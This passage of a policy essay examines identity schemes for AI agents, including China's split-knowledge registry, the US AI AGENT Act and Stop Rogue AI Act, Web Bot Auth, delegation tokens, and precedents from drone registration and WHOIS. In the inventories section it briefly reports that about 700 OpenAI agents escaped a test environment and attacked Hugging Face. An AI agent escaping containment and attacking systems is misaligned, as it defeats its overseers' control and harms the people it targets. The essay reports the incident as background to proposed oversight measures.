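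Even one proof per session lets services link an agent's activity, because the agent has the same public name everywhere. Finer recording gives services more detail to link, and that detail may reveal the principal without the government's help. For example, an agent that books one household's medical appointments is easy to connect to that household.

Signed messages have another drawback. If a marketplace leaks an ordinary chat log, the seller can dispute that his agent wrote it. Anyone can verify a signed log, so even an honest seller loses that defence.

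Using a separate agent for each part of life would make it harder for companies to link a person's activities, but the Center could still link them because all of one person's agents share a reference number. Giving each agent a different number would prevent this, though it would complicate revocation and tracing.

A sensible compromise would require proof for each payment but not for browsing. The design allows this because each service decides whether to require proof, but services could also require it for everything. Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, though the builders acknowledge that the practical pressure to do it will grow as more services require proof.

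### Who should control the link

The paper compares three ways of controlling the link between agent and principal. One option is for users to hold their own credentials, as with the Swiss e-ID, and decide what to reveal. This protects them from the state, but a fraudster can refuse to identify himself. Another is for the state to hold the link, as in the Chinese design, so that tracing does not depend on the user's cooperation.

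The third option is to divide control cryptographically. Five bodies might each hold part of a key, with any three needed to recover a name, so two corrupt bodies could not do it alone. The builders concede that this resists abuse better than their own system. They chose the institutional split because the ministry's service already offered anonymous checks, and a cryptographic split would have meant rebuilding that service. They also note that the state would probably appoint all five bodies, and that a legitimate trace would fail if fewer than three were available.

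The paper bases the choice between these options on whether principals have more to fear from companies or from the state. It favours state-held escrow if companies are the greater threat and user control if the state is. The legal stakes and the quality of the courts can change the answer. The framework's answer is "do not deploy escrow here" where nobody can show that judges restrain the tracing authority.

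A country's residents will answer this question differently. The phone seller may worry mostly about a marketplace exploiting his data, while a journalist has more reason to fear the police. A single national system would give them both the same protection, and the journalist has more to lose if that protection is the wrong kind.

The framework also predicts that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards. It would then be hard to hold agents accountable across those countries' borders. Agreements between countries to recognise each other's agent identities will show whether the builders are right.

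### When one state can compel both agencies

The builders say that Chinese authorities can identify anyone in the system by lawfully compelling both agencies. No technical control blocks an improper request. The need for two orders should deter an official acting alone, since each agency can log its own step. But no overseer can currently combine the two logs into a complete trace, which would make systematic abuse hard to prove.

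The separation is even weaker in an ordinary criminal case. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, so detectives investigating the phone fraud would get the name from their own ministry, and only the Center would be an outside body. Chinese police also generally authorise their own searches, without asking a judge.

The paper describes tracing an agent to a person, but officials could use the same records to trace a person to her agents. An official who started with a journalist's name could get her reference number from the ministry and a list of her agents from the Center, then collect the proofs that services had kept. This search could reveal much of what she had used her agents for, while a fraud investigation may need only the identity of one agent's principal.

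Revocation is open to similar misuse. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,300 depositors in troubled rural banks by turning their Covid health codes red. Many had planned to travel to demand their money. After a public outcry, the authorities punished the officials responsible. The depositors could tell something was wrong because their codes had changed colour, but people would see no such sign if the authorities traced their agents.

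The paper leaves open whether China meets its condition about the courts. There is good reason to think it does not, because in 2017 the country's most senior judge, Zhou Qiang, told courts to resist the idea of judicial independence. China should therefore not deploy the system under the builders' own rule. The builders propose an independent overseer, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, which would make abuse easier to notice. But the state that holds both halves would have to create these safeguards and tolerate what they revealed.

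### The internet ID behind it

The ministry's half of the system is part of a national internet ID, whose rules took effect in July 2025. Chinese law already required many online platforms to verify users' real identities, which left copies of personal details with many companies. Under the new rules, users can prove their identity through the ministry's service instead. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, the platform then may not demand the personal details themselves unless the user agrees or another law requires them.

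The newspaper's July 2026 explainer, which draws on official material, describes pilots in education, health care, parcel delivery and transport. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, expects that people will eventually use the ID wherever they now show a document, including when they withdraw cash.

Critics worry more about what the state could learn and do. When officials published draft rules in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at the same university, compared the scheme to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity. Her post on the social network Weibo soon disappeared. Xiao Qiang, who studies internet freedom at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in 2025 that a unified state system could monitor users and block them in real time.

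The official case and the criticism can both be right, because a system can reduce what companies know while making the state more powerful. The scheme is voluntary, but refusing it will become harder if Zheng's forecast comes true. In one respect, the agent system exposes less to the ministry than the internet ID does. Zheng says that people using the internet ID go through a new check each time, whereas a principal goes through the ministry only once and later calls by the principal's agents don't go through it.

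### The June standard and the planned launch

On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator released a standard for connecting AI agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard is meant to create a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents. The standard is guidance that companies do not have to follow.

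The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains how registration works. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials that the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The explanation doesn't mention dividing knowledge between organizations, as the Center and the police ministry do, so a company could follow the standard without giving principals that protection.

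The state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that standards for auditing agents and for their transactions would come next. The auditing standard may matter more for privacy than the code if it determines what companies must record and how long they must keep it.

The split-knowledge system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, but by early December its operators had apparently not announced a launch. They may have postponed it or started quietly. Meanwhile, other Chinese bodies went ahead with their own schemes.

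| Scheme | Who is behind it | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Split-knowledge system | State Information Center, with CNNIC and the police ministry's identity service | Launch due by September, apparently not announced |
| Agent identity network | CAICT, a state research academy | Trials in Beijing and Xiamen; open to applicants by October |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | CNNIC, Alibaba Cloud and others | On Alibaba Cloud's website by October |
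| Registration platform presented at the Wuzhen internet conference | Not named in news coverage | Released in November |

CNNIC appears twice in this list, which suggests that it has not committed itself to the split-knowledge design. According to the technology site IT168, its platform with Alibaba Cloud uses domain names, certificates and a registration log that nobody can secretly alter. The site's report on the launch mentions neither the State Information Center nor the police ministry.

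These schemes mostly address companies' needs. The Xiamen Daily reports that the first real application on CAICT's network traces the origin of traded goods. A CAICT official, Li Bingqi, told the newspaper that a service network would establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also called the network strategically necessary because it would give China more influence over the rules for agents. The Securities Times reports that CAICT has invited developers, telecom operators, internet companies and universities, among others, to apply.

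Several schemes are running, so no single one is unavoidable yet. But the organisers want agents to work across platforms. At Wuzhen, participants called for a common trust framework covering how agents find each other, negotiate and carry out tasks, according to Science and Technology Daily. If the schemes converge, the choice of design will matter more, because a principal who dislikes the surviving scheme will have no alternative.

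### Judging consent without open opposition

In China, a lack of visible opposition to agent identifiers is very weak evidence that people accept them, because the government restricts independent organisations and censors can remove criticism before many people read it. People in Britain, Australia and Switzerland, by contrast, showed what they thought of identity schemes by campaigning, signing petitions or voting.

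The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users and reported in 2019 that 80% approved of social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. Many respondents may have sincerely wanted protection from fraud, a serious problem in China. But some may have hesitated to criticise a government policy, so the survey is only limited evidence of public support.

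Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents several harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without exposing any individual's answer. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and found in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. People may conceal less about a technical subject like agent identifiers, but a survey on that subject should test for it.

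Published criticism could also make the Chinese public seem more relaxed about state control than it is, because it is safer to publish worries about companies than about the police. In a November 2026 commentary on a Chinese news portal, Huang Qingjia asks whether platforms that hold all the master keys to agents' identities would become too powerful, and whether people would rent or sell those identities. He wants every agent's actions to be traceable to a responsible party and doesn't ask whether the state might abuse that ability. This is a single commentary, so it cannot represent Chinese opinion.

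Enrolment figures will be poor evidence of consent if banks and marketplaces admit only linked agents. A large trade in rented identities would be more informative because it would suggest that many people wanted to avoid the system, though some buyers would be criminals.

The builders plan to publish the number of agents and traces after launch, where government rules permit. They say they will not treat a low number of traces as a success, because it could equally mean that few people use the system. Better evidence of restraint would be how many tracing requests the agencies refused and how many people successfully appealed against revocation. The builders have not yet described a way for principals to appeal.

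## American registry bills and the web standards that identify agents

China has several state-backed identity schemes for AI agents, while the United States has none so far. One bill in Congress would create a federal registry of companies and people who run agents, and another would have the government write standards for identifying agents. Engineers and companies are already changing how agents identify themselves to websites, which they can do without a legislature's approval. If a few popular websites adopted a rule, it could therefore affect more people than either bill.

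### Who would register under the AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is mainly a competition measure. It would give customers of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers the right to appoint an agent of their choice. The platforms would have to build an interface for these agents and offer it on fair terms. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors would mean less advertising revenue. Amazon has changed its code to keep competing agents out, though its chief executive has said he is open to admitting them.

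Under the draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), an agent could use the interface only if its provider had registered with the FTC. The draft defines a provider as anyone who operates or offers such agents, including a person who runs one for herself. Someone who installed an agent on her own laptop would therefore have to register, while someone who used a company's agent would not. People often run their own software to keep their data away from companies, and they would be the only ordinary users who had to join a federal registry.

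Providers could register by attesting that they met the FTC's terms, and the agency or an independent certification body would evaluate them within 180 days. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, explains that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the quiz through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data.

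The draft does not specify what a registry entry would contain, and descriptions of the registry differ. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) promised a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects it to catalogue providers and "track designations", which are users' choices of agent. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. But the draft requires only that a platform can verify a request made on a user's behalf. A platform could do that by asking the user to log in and approve the agent, without telling the FTC anything about the user.

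A list of designations would show the government which agents each person used and on which platforms, while a list of providers would reveal little about most people. The draft also sets up a working group on fraud and mistakes by agents that would include the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who might well want the list of designations. The draft leaves the decision to the FTC, but Congress could rule out that list by adding one sentence that limits entries to providers.

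### What users would get, and what they could refuse

In return for access, agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. An agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, and not benefit itself at the user's expense. It could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling, and it would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent. When setting fines, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a company that harmed millions of users could face a very large penalty.

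The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for any she had told it to delete. The log would therefore be mainly a tool for the user, whereas Britain's identity register would have kept its log of checks whether or not the person wanted it. The drawback of letting users delete records is that a person could use her agent to cheat somebody and then delete the evidence.

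Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet build the records the draft bill requires. Developers cannot reliably show why an agent acted as it did, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill also does not settle who pays when an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" chooses one that costs far more than the user expected. Supporters of identifying agents usually start from liability, but a registry would only help the hotel identify the other party to a dispute.

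Registration would be voluntary in that nobody has to offer an agent or use the new interface. An unregistered agent could still try to use the ordinary website through its user's browser, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes the bill does not address. If platforms blocked such agents, registration would become compulsory in practice, much as flying made REAL ID hard to refuse. The FTC could also cut a provider off from every large platform at once by deregistering it. The draft allows this only for breaches of the duties to users, but Goodman warns that the registration requirement may assume the agency is more independent than it is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, which makes it easier for a president to pressure the FTC over a provider he dislikes.

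The bill is before the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although Warner could reintroduce it.

### Inventories and "birth certificates"

Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he introduced his bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried it out after escaping from a test environment. A registry of consumer agents would not have listed them, because they were not offered to consumers and did not request access.

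A House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with this problem. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards that help organisations keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, and cut off its access at any time. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. Most organisations could ignore the standards, but companies bidding for federal contracts would be under pressure to meet them.

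Each organisation would keep its own inventory, so the bill would not create a central register. Its privacy effects would fall mainly on employees. A company has good reason to know if an unapproved agent is reading its customer files, but a log of everything an approved agent does for an employee is also a detailed record of her working day.

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, lists the security company Palo Alto Networks, the domain name seller GoDaddy and the network company Infoblox among the bill's supporters. Infoblox particularly welcomed standards that build on the domain name system. These companies understand the problem, but they also sell products that organisations might buy to meet the standards. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, also support the bill. Sabin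 notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

Civil-liberties groups do not seem to have campaigned against either bill as they did against REAL ID. Warner's bill would give people a new right and mostly register companies, while the House bill concerns organisations' own networks. Both bills are also far from becoming law, so the lack of a campaign is weak evidence that people would accept a registry. Most of the early criticism has come from specialists, as it did in Estonia.

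In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would cover agents on government systems, where his office planned to start testing tools that autumn. An intelligence agency has to know which agent is opening a classified file, and its staff already expect it to record what they do. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate, which makes it sound broader than it is, as if it would cover everyone's agents.

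Without waiting for Congress, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents and control what they may do. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on NIST's blog, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST cannot compel companies to follow its standards, but either bill would give its work on agents more force, through the FTC's rules or federal contracts.

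### How a website checks a signed request

Websites have long recognised programs by their internet addresses and by a line of text in which each program describes itself. Any program can copy that text, and many programs may share an address. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures instead. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the method, and OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent in a similar way.

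1. The provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. When the agent asks for a page, it attaches a signature made with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, and the request shows where to find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copied the request could not use it at another site or after it had expired.
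4. The site decides whether to admit the agent, limit its requests or turn it away.

This supplies the proof of identity that Estonia's agent code lacks by itself. But a signature does not show whether the agent will behave well. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the web's new identity layer identifies an agent without showing whether a site should let it in.

How much the signature reveals about the user depends on how many people share the key. If a provider signs for all its customers with one key, the site learns only which company's agent is visiting, but if each customer's agent has its own key, the site can recognise that customer every time. Someone who runs her own agent would be the only person using its key, so she would be easy to recognise. She could avoid this by changing the key often, but a site might not trust a key it had never seen.

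### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose a woman asks her agent to plan a trip, and it gives the hotel booking to another company's agent. The hotel needs to know that this sub-agent is allowed to spend her money. If the first agent handed over her password, the sub-agent could do anything she could do with that account.

OAuth, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without their password, offers a safer method. The first agent holds a token, a small signed file that sets out what the agent may do. The sub-agent presents this token and proof of its own identity to an authorisation server, which issues a narrower token that might permit one hotel booking for up to $300. The new token can name the sub-agent as its user and the woman as the person the sub-agent is acting for. If the sub-agent brings in a third agent, the next token can list both agents in order.

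This works best when everyone trusts the same server. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens were designed for one organisation and a few steps, and do not adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, wrote on an IETF mailing list that some services in the chain may use a browser cookie or an API key (a password for programs) instead of OAuth, and engineers would then need a way to connect the tokens on either side.

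The tokens can also reveal more than the hotel needs to know, which is only that someone has authorised the booking and that it will get paid. They can reveal which other agents worked on the trip, or include an identifier for the woman that her insurer and pharmacy also receive.

### The traceability session in San Francisco

In November 2026 the IETF held a session in San Francisco on a proposal called AUDIT, which would make it easier to follow a task across several agents and companies. Kühlewind (2026) argues in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that each company's logs capture only part of what happened. There is no common way to connect what the user wanted, who passed on her authority, what permission each agent had and what it did. Under the proposal, services would keep records in a common format and pass along information that links them. An architecture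 draft on the IETF website includes payments and long-running agents among its examples. If the woman's sub-agent booked a non-refundable room against her wishes, the linked records could show where the instruction got lost.

Engineers disagreed about whether this needed a new working group. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, and the proposal lists six of them. The IETF declined a request for a session in July, four months before the San Francisco meeting. According to Flanagan, participants in a neighbouring session at that meeting discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, which may be working for only one person.

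Flanagan left the meetings worried that users' activity could be correlated across services. She argues that a service can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, but the information that services exchange to establish trust in the agent may identify the user anyway. Ordinary web tracking shows which pages someone visited. An agent's requests can also show what the user was trying to achieve, what limits they set and which decisions they were willing to hand over. Someone who could link these requests might learn that the same person was looking for cheaper housing and working out whether they could afford to retire. Engineers have spent years trying to limit tracking across websites, and identifiers for agents could bring it back.

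The table shows what the hotel would learn from each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the hotel learns | What could join it to other services' records |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with a shared key | Which provider's agent is visiting | Little, because other customers use the same key |
| Token for one booking | What the agent may book and spend | Her identifier, if other services receive the same one |
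| Token that lists earlier agents | Also which agents passed on the task | The combination of agents, if it is unusual |
| Shared audit information | Also which larger task the booking belongs to | The reference that connects the steps, by design |

As the last row shows, Flanagan's worry is hard to address through design because joining records, which she fears, is also what makes a trace useful. One answer is to give every service a different reference and let only the woman's own provider, which ran the task anyway, match them after she or a victim complains. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than she expected between the IETF's work on AI and that of the W3C, which sets standards for the web. This should help the standards work together, but it also means that no single group is responsible for what they reveal in combination.

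### A permanent registry that one person has proposed

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) goes much further than AUDIT. The draft has no official standing, although it appears on the IETF's website in the IETF's format. Individuals can post such drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and no IETF group has adopted this one.

Drake proposes a single worldwide registry that would give each agent a permanent identifier. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity would need a separate physical security chip. This addresses a weakness in other schemes, including China's, where a dishonest seller can return with a new agent that buyers do not recognise. At those levels, the seller would have to buy another chip for each new identity. Agents without a chip could still register at a lower level.

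The registry would not record what agents did, but services could file an agent's behaviour under its permanent identifier and share those records with each other. If a woman ran a single agent on her laptop, its identifier could come to identify her. The registry would also keep each identifier and its history after the agent had stopped operating. Britain's Parliament gave ministers two months to destroy the country's identity register, but Drake's design would deliberately give nobody the authority to erase this one.

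### Compulsion without a law

Private companies could make identification necessary before any government does. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, helped develop Web Bot Auth. In 2025 it began to recognise a category of "signed agents", which providers apply to Cloudflare to join and its customers can choose to admit. Critics fear that if most sites admitted only recognised agents, small developers and people who run their own agents would need one company's approval to use much of the web. No legislature would have voted for this, so opponents would have no law to repeal or challenge in court.

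Large retailers can also demand identification. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon argued that outside agents should operate openly and respect a retailer's decision on whether to admit them. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, who doesn't have to disclose what software she uses.

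Cloudflare responds to the charge of gatekeeping by saying that the standard is open. Anyone can publish a key, any site can check a signature without Cloudflare, and each site's owner decides which agents to admit. Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials that would let a site limit how often an agent visits without learning whose it is. Sites do need some protection, since badly designed agents can overload them. The summary of Warner's bill gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. If sites could not tell good agents from bad ones, many would probably block them all.

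The reply defends the standard more convincingly than the list. An open way to sign requests does not help a developer if most sites ignore the signature, and many site owners will keep their filter's default settings. Warner's bill would reduce this problem on the largest platforms by requiring them to admit registered agents and report to the FTC when they turn one away. But it would add a federal gatekeeper, and it would not cover the many smaller sites that rely on a company like Cloudflare.

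### Chat logs in a copyright case

Once a company keeps a log, others may ask for it for reasons unrelated to identifying agents. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and a federal court in New York later combined the case with suits by other publishers and authors. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's records to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work.

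In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included "temporary" chats and conversations that users had deleted, both of which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. Some users tried to object that the case had nothing to do with them, but Wang did not let them join it. The order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Ordinary users were protected only by the company's deletion policy, which a court could suspend. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

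That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a random sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. The plaintiffs had originally asked for 120 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated to the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He reasoned that the safeguards were adequate and that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records. The sample came from 2022 to 2024, so it was separate from the logs OpenAI had been saving under the first order.

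The judges' position was reasonable. The publishers could not test OpenAI's account of its product without seeing how people used it, and a company should not be able to destroy evidence by following its own deletion schedule. The lawyers also had to keep the conversations confidential. But people had typed these messages to get help with their lives, and removing names from messages does not always hide who wrote them. In 2006 reporters identified a woman in Georgia from internet searches that AOL had published under a number instead of her name.

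The existing records became relevant to a dispute between companies, a use that nobody had planned. This happened without any agency asking for new powers or any legislature amending a law.

An agent's log would be more revealing than most chats, since it would also contain purchases, official forms and messages to other people. The right to delete records in Warner's draft would usually help, but a judge could order a provider to keep them, as Wang did. Businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data were safer, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A legal duty to log everything would remove that protection, unless the law let providers encrypt each log with a key that only the user held. Lawyers would then have to ask the user for the key, and she could at least contest the request in court.

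## Registers of machines: drones, domain names and high-risk AI systems

Supporters of registering AI agents can object that national identity cards are the wrong comparison, because an agent is a thing, and governments have registered cars, ships and aircraft for generations without much protest. Blycha and colleagues would similarly register AI systems as legal objects, and they argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

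The objection has some merit, but a register of things can still expose the people who own them. American drone owners fought over a drone register for years, and European privacy law closed a public directory of domain name owners. But privacy groups wanted the EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems to cover more.

### Drones and their owners

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, ordered hobbyists to register their drones. According to *That Won't Fly*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, registration cost $5 for owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds, and about 760,000 hobbyists signed up.

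John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, sued over the FAA's registration rule for model aircraft. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft flown for fun within certain safety limits. A federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for model aircraft in *Taylor v. Huerta* in May 2017. Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft* quotes the judges as saying they "must follow the statute as written". Congress restored the rule within months through the annual defence bill. In the later case *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Chief Judge Garland (2018) recalled that the rule had put new duties and penalties on people who previously had no obligations to the FAA.

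Taylor won because the FAA had exceeded its powers, so the ruling is poor evidence of how drone owners felt about registration. The Indian government's order linking phone numbers to Aadhaar failed in court for a similar reason, because no law authorised it.

The drone register is also partly a list of people. Commercial operators register each drone, but hobbyists can register once and use the same number on every drone they own. FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) therefore counts 453,635 commercial drones but 371,334 recreational flyers. In 2019 the FAA proposed a separate registration for every drone, then dropped the idea after reading the comments. This spared hobbyists some paperwork, but a single number makes it easier to connect one person's drones. Designers of agent registers face the same choice, which is harder because one person's assistant may create dozens of sub-agents in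 a day.

### The flight log that the FAA dropped

A register of owners doesn't show where drones are flying. At the end of 2019 the FAA proposed Remote ID, which it likened to a digital number plate. Drones would have reported their identity and position over the internet to private service suppliers, which would have kept the reports for six months. Many drones would also have broadcast the same details by radio.

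The FAA received about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists, according to its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the benefits of an internet connection did not justify the costs and the loss of privacy, and that a local broadcast would be enough to identify hostile drones. Others feared that police would use the records to monitor journalists, or that an attack on the suppliers could ground thousands of drones at once. Many objections were not about privacy. Rural pilots often had no signal, and several people pointed out that adding a drone to a phone contract usually cost $30 to $70 a month.

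The FAA dropped the internet requirement. Most drones must now broadcast an identifier, their position and the control station's position by radio, but only from take-off to shutdown. Newer models can broadcast a session ID instead of their serial number, which is meant to give the operator more privacy. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcasting module, or fly without one at sites the FAA has recognised at the request of clubs and schools.

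It is hard to tell how much of this change was due to privacy concerns. The FAA cited public opposition, but it also cited technical problems, which prospective suppliers had raised in early 2020 and which it admitted it had not foreseen. The new version was also cheaper, at an estimated net cost of about $227 million over ten years instead of $582 million. As with Britain's identity cards, privacy campaigners gained allies who had practical objections and might not otherwise have joined them.

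Local broadcasting also reduces privacy, because anyone nearby with a suitable phone can see where the pilot is standing. NBAA (2021), a business aviation association, wanted only police, security and safety agencies to receive that information. Aviation Today (2021) reported that Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, opposed the final rule because it left out the internet option. AirMap, which made software for managing drone traffic, had argued that an internet system could show the police more than it showed the public and protect delivery customers.

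They had a point, since a hobbyist may be more likely to meet an angry neighbour than to interest a government analyst. But the suppliers' records would have let somebody search six months of past flights, while a neighbour sees only the flight in progress. The FAA chose to expose pilots briefly to people nearby rather than build a lasting record of where pilots had been.

### Why the broadcast was not a search

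Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, still objected to Remote ID, arguing that it tracked pilots without a warrant and so violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court that had heard Taylor's cases, rejected his challenge and doubted that flying a drone outdoors was private at all.

The judges compared Remote ID with *Carpenter*, a 2018 case in which the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. A phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner, but recreational pilots flew about seven times a month on average, for a total of 94 minutes. By Brennan's own estimate, a receiver had to be within about a mile of the drone to pick up the signal. The judges concluded that when a pilot shares her drone's momentary position, it "says little about anything else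 in her life".

The court also relied on the FAA's decision to drop the proposed internet reports. The rule did not authorise anyone to collect flight data for the police to search later, and the FAA had said it did not plan to log it. The court could not have reasoned this way if the agency had kept its first proposal, so drone owners lost partly because the FAA had already accepted their objection to the log.

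The ruling leaves pilots free to sue over particular uses of the rule, because Brennan challenged the whole rule before the FAA had enforced it against him. To win, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every application.

An AI agent resembles the phone in *Carpenter* more than it resembles a drone. It may work for its principal all day, and a request to compare fertility clinics or find a cheaper flat reveals far more about that person than a drone's position does. Its actions also leave records with the companies it deals with, so an observer doesn't need to be within a mile of it.

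### Who can match a number to an owner

In 2022 the judges were somewhat reassured because only the FAA could match a drone's serial number to its owner. The agency told them that it would have to invite public comment and then amend its rules on records before police could match the data for purposes beyond aviation safety and security.

Police access has since grown. *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026) describes a system that searches the FAA's registration and flight authorisation records together. The FAA says most police forces still send requests through an intermediary, but some can search directly through the Department of Homeland Security. GAO reports that in March 2026 FAA officials demonstrated an app that shows police the registration data of drones flying in the area.

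The judges had foreseen that access might widen, so the wider access does not show that the FAA broke a promise. The tool also usefully lets police quickly rule out a drone whose owner has permission to fly. It does not receive the broadcasts or track anyone, but a police force could set up its own receivers, store what they picked up and look up the owners. That would recreate locally much of the log that the FAA had dropped. Similarly, number plates reveal little until cameras read every one that passes, as police cameras did in Estonia.

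Internet reporting may also return in some form. The FAA dropped it only "for the time being", because pilots generally had to keep their drones in sight. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that a rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the same proposal would have the FAA oversee companies that supply automated data services to such flights. Many of these drones will belong to businesses, which have less to fear from a flight record, but a delivery drone's route shows which household ordered something.

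### Domain names and the end of open WHOIS

Companies called registrars sell domain names such as example.com. Until 2018, ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, required registrars to publish most owners' names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers in WHOIS, a directory that dated from the early 1980s.

WHOIS made sense when domain owners were mostly universities and companies whose engineers needed to reach each other. But someone who wrote a personal blog had to publish her home address, give false details or pay a proxy service to be listed in her place. Spammers copied the contact details in bulk, and a stalker could look up a critic's address in seconds. European data protection authorities objected to the directory for about 15 years.

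The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which brought much larger fines, took effect on 25 May 2018. A week earlier, ICANN adopted temporary rules under which registrars kept collecting domain owners' details but hid most personal information from the public. People can now usually contact an owner through a web form or a forwarding address, but an investigator who wants the owner's name has to ask the registrar and show a legitimate interest.

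Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers objected to hiding these records, with good reason. A researcher who found one fraudulent website could previously search WHOIS for the same phone number and find hundreds of others. Linking records this way helped stalkers, but it also helped catch criminals, and asking registrars about one domain name at a time is much slower. Critics also complained that registrars could hide the details of companies, which the GDPR does not protect in the way it protects people.

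The EU later addressed part of this complaint. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires accurate registration data, publication of the details that are not personal, and a reply to justified requests for access within 72 hours. The register survived the dispute, which was over who could read it, and the resulting rules treat people and companies differently.

### The EU's register of high-risk AI

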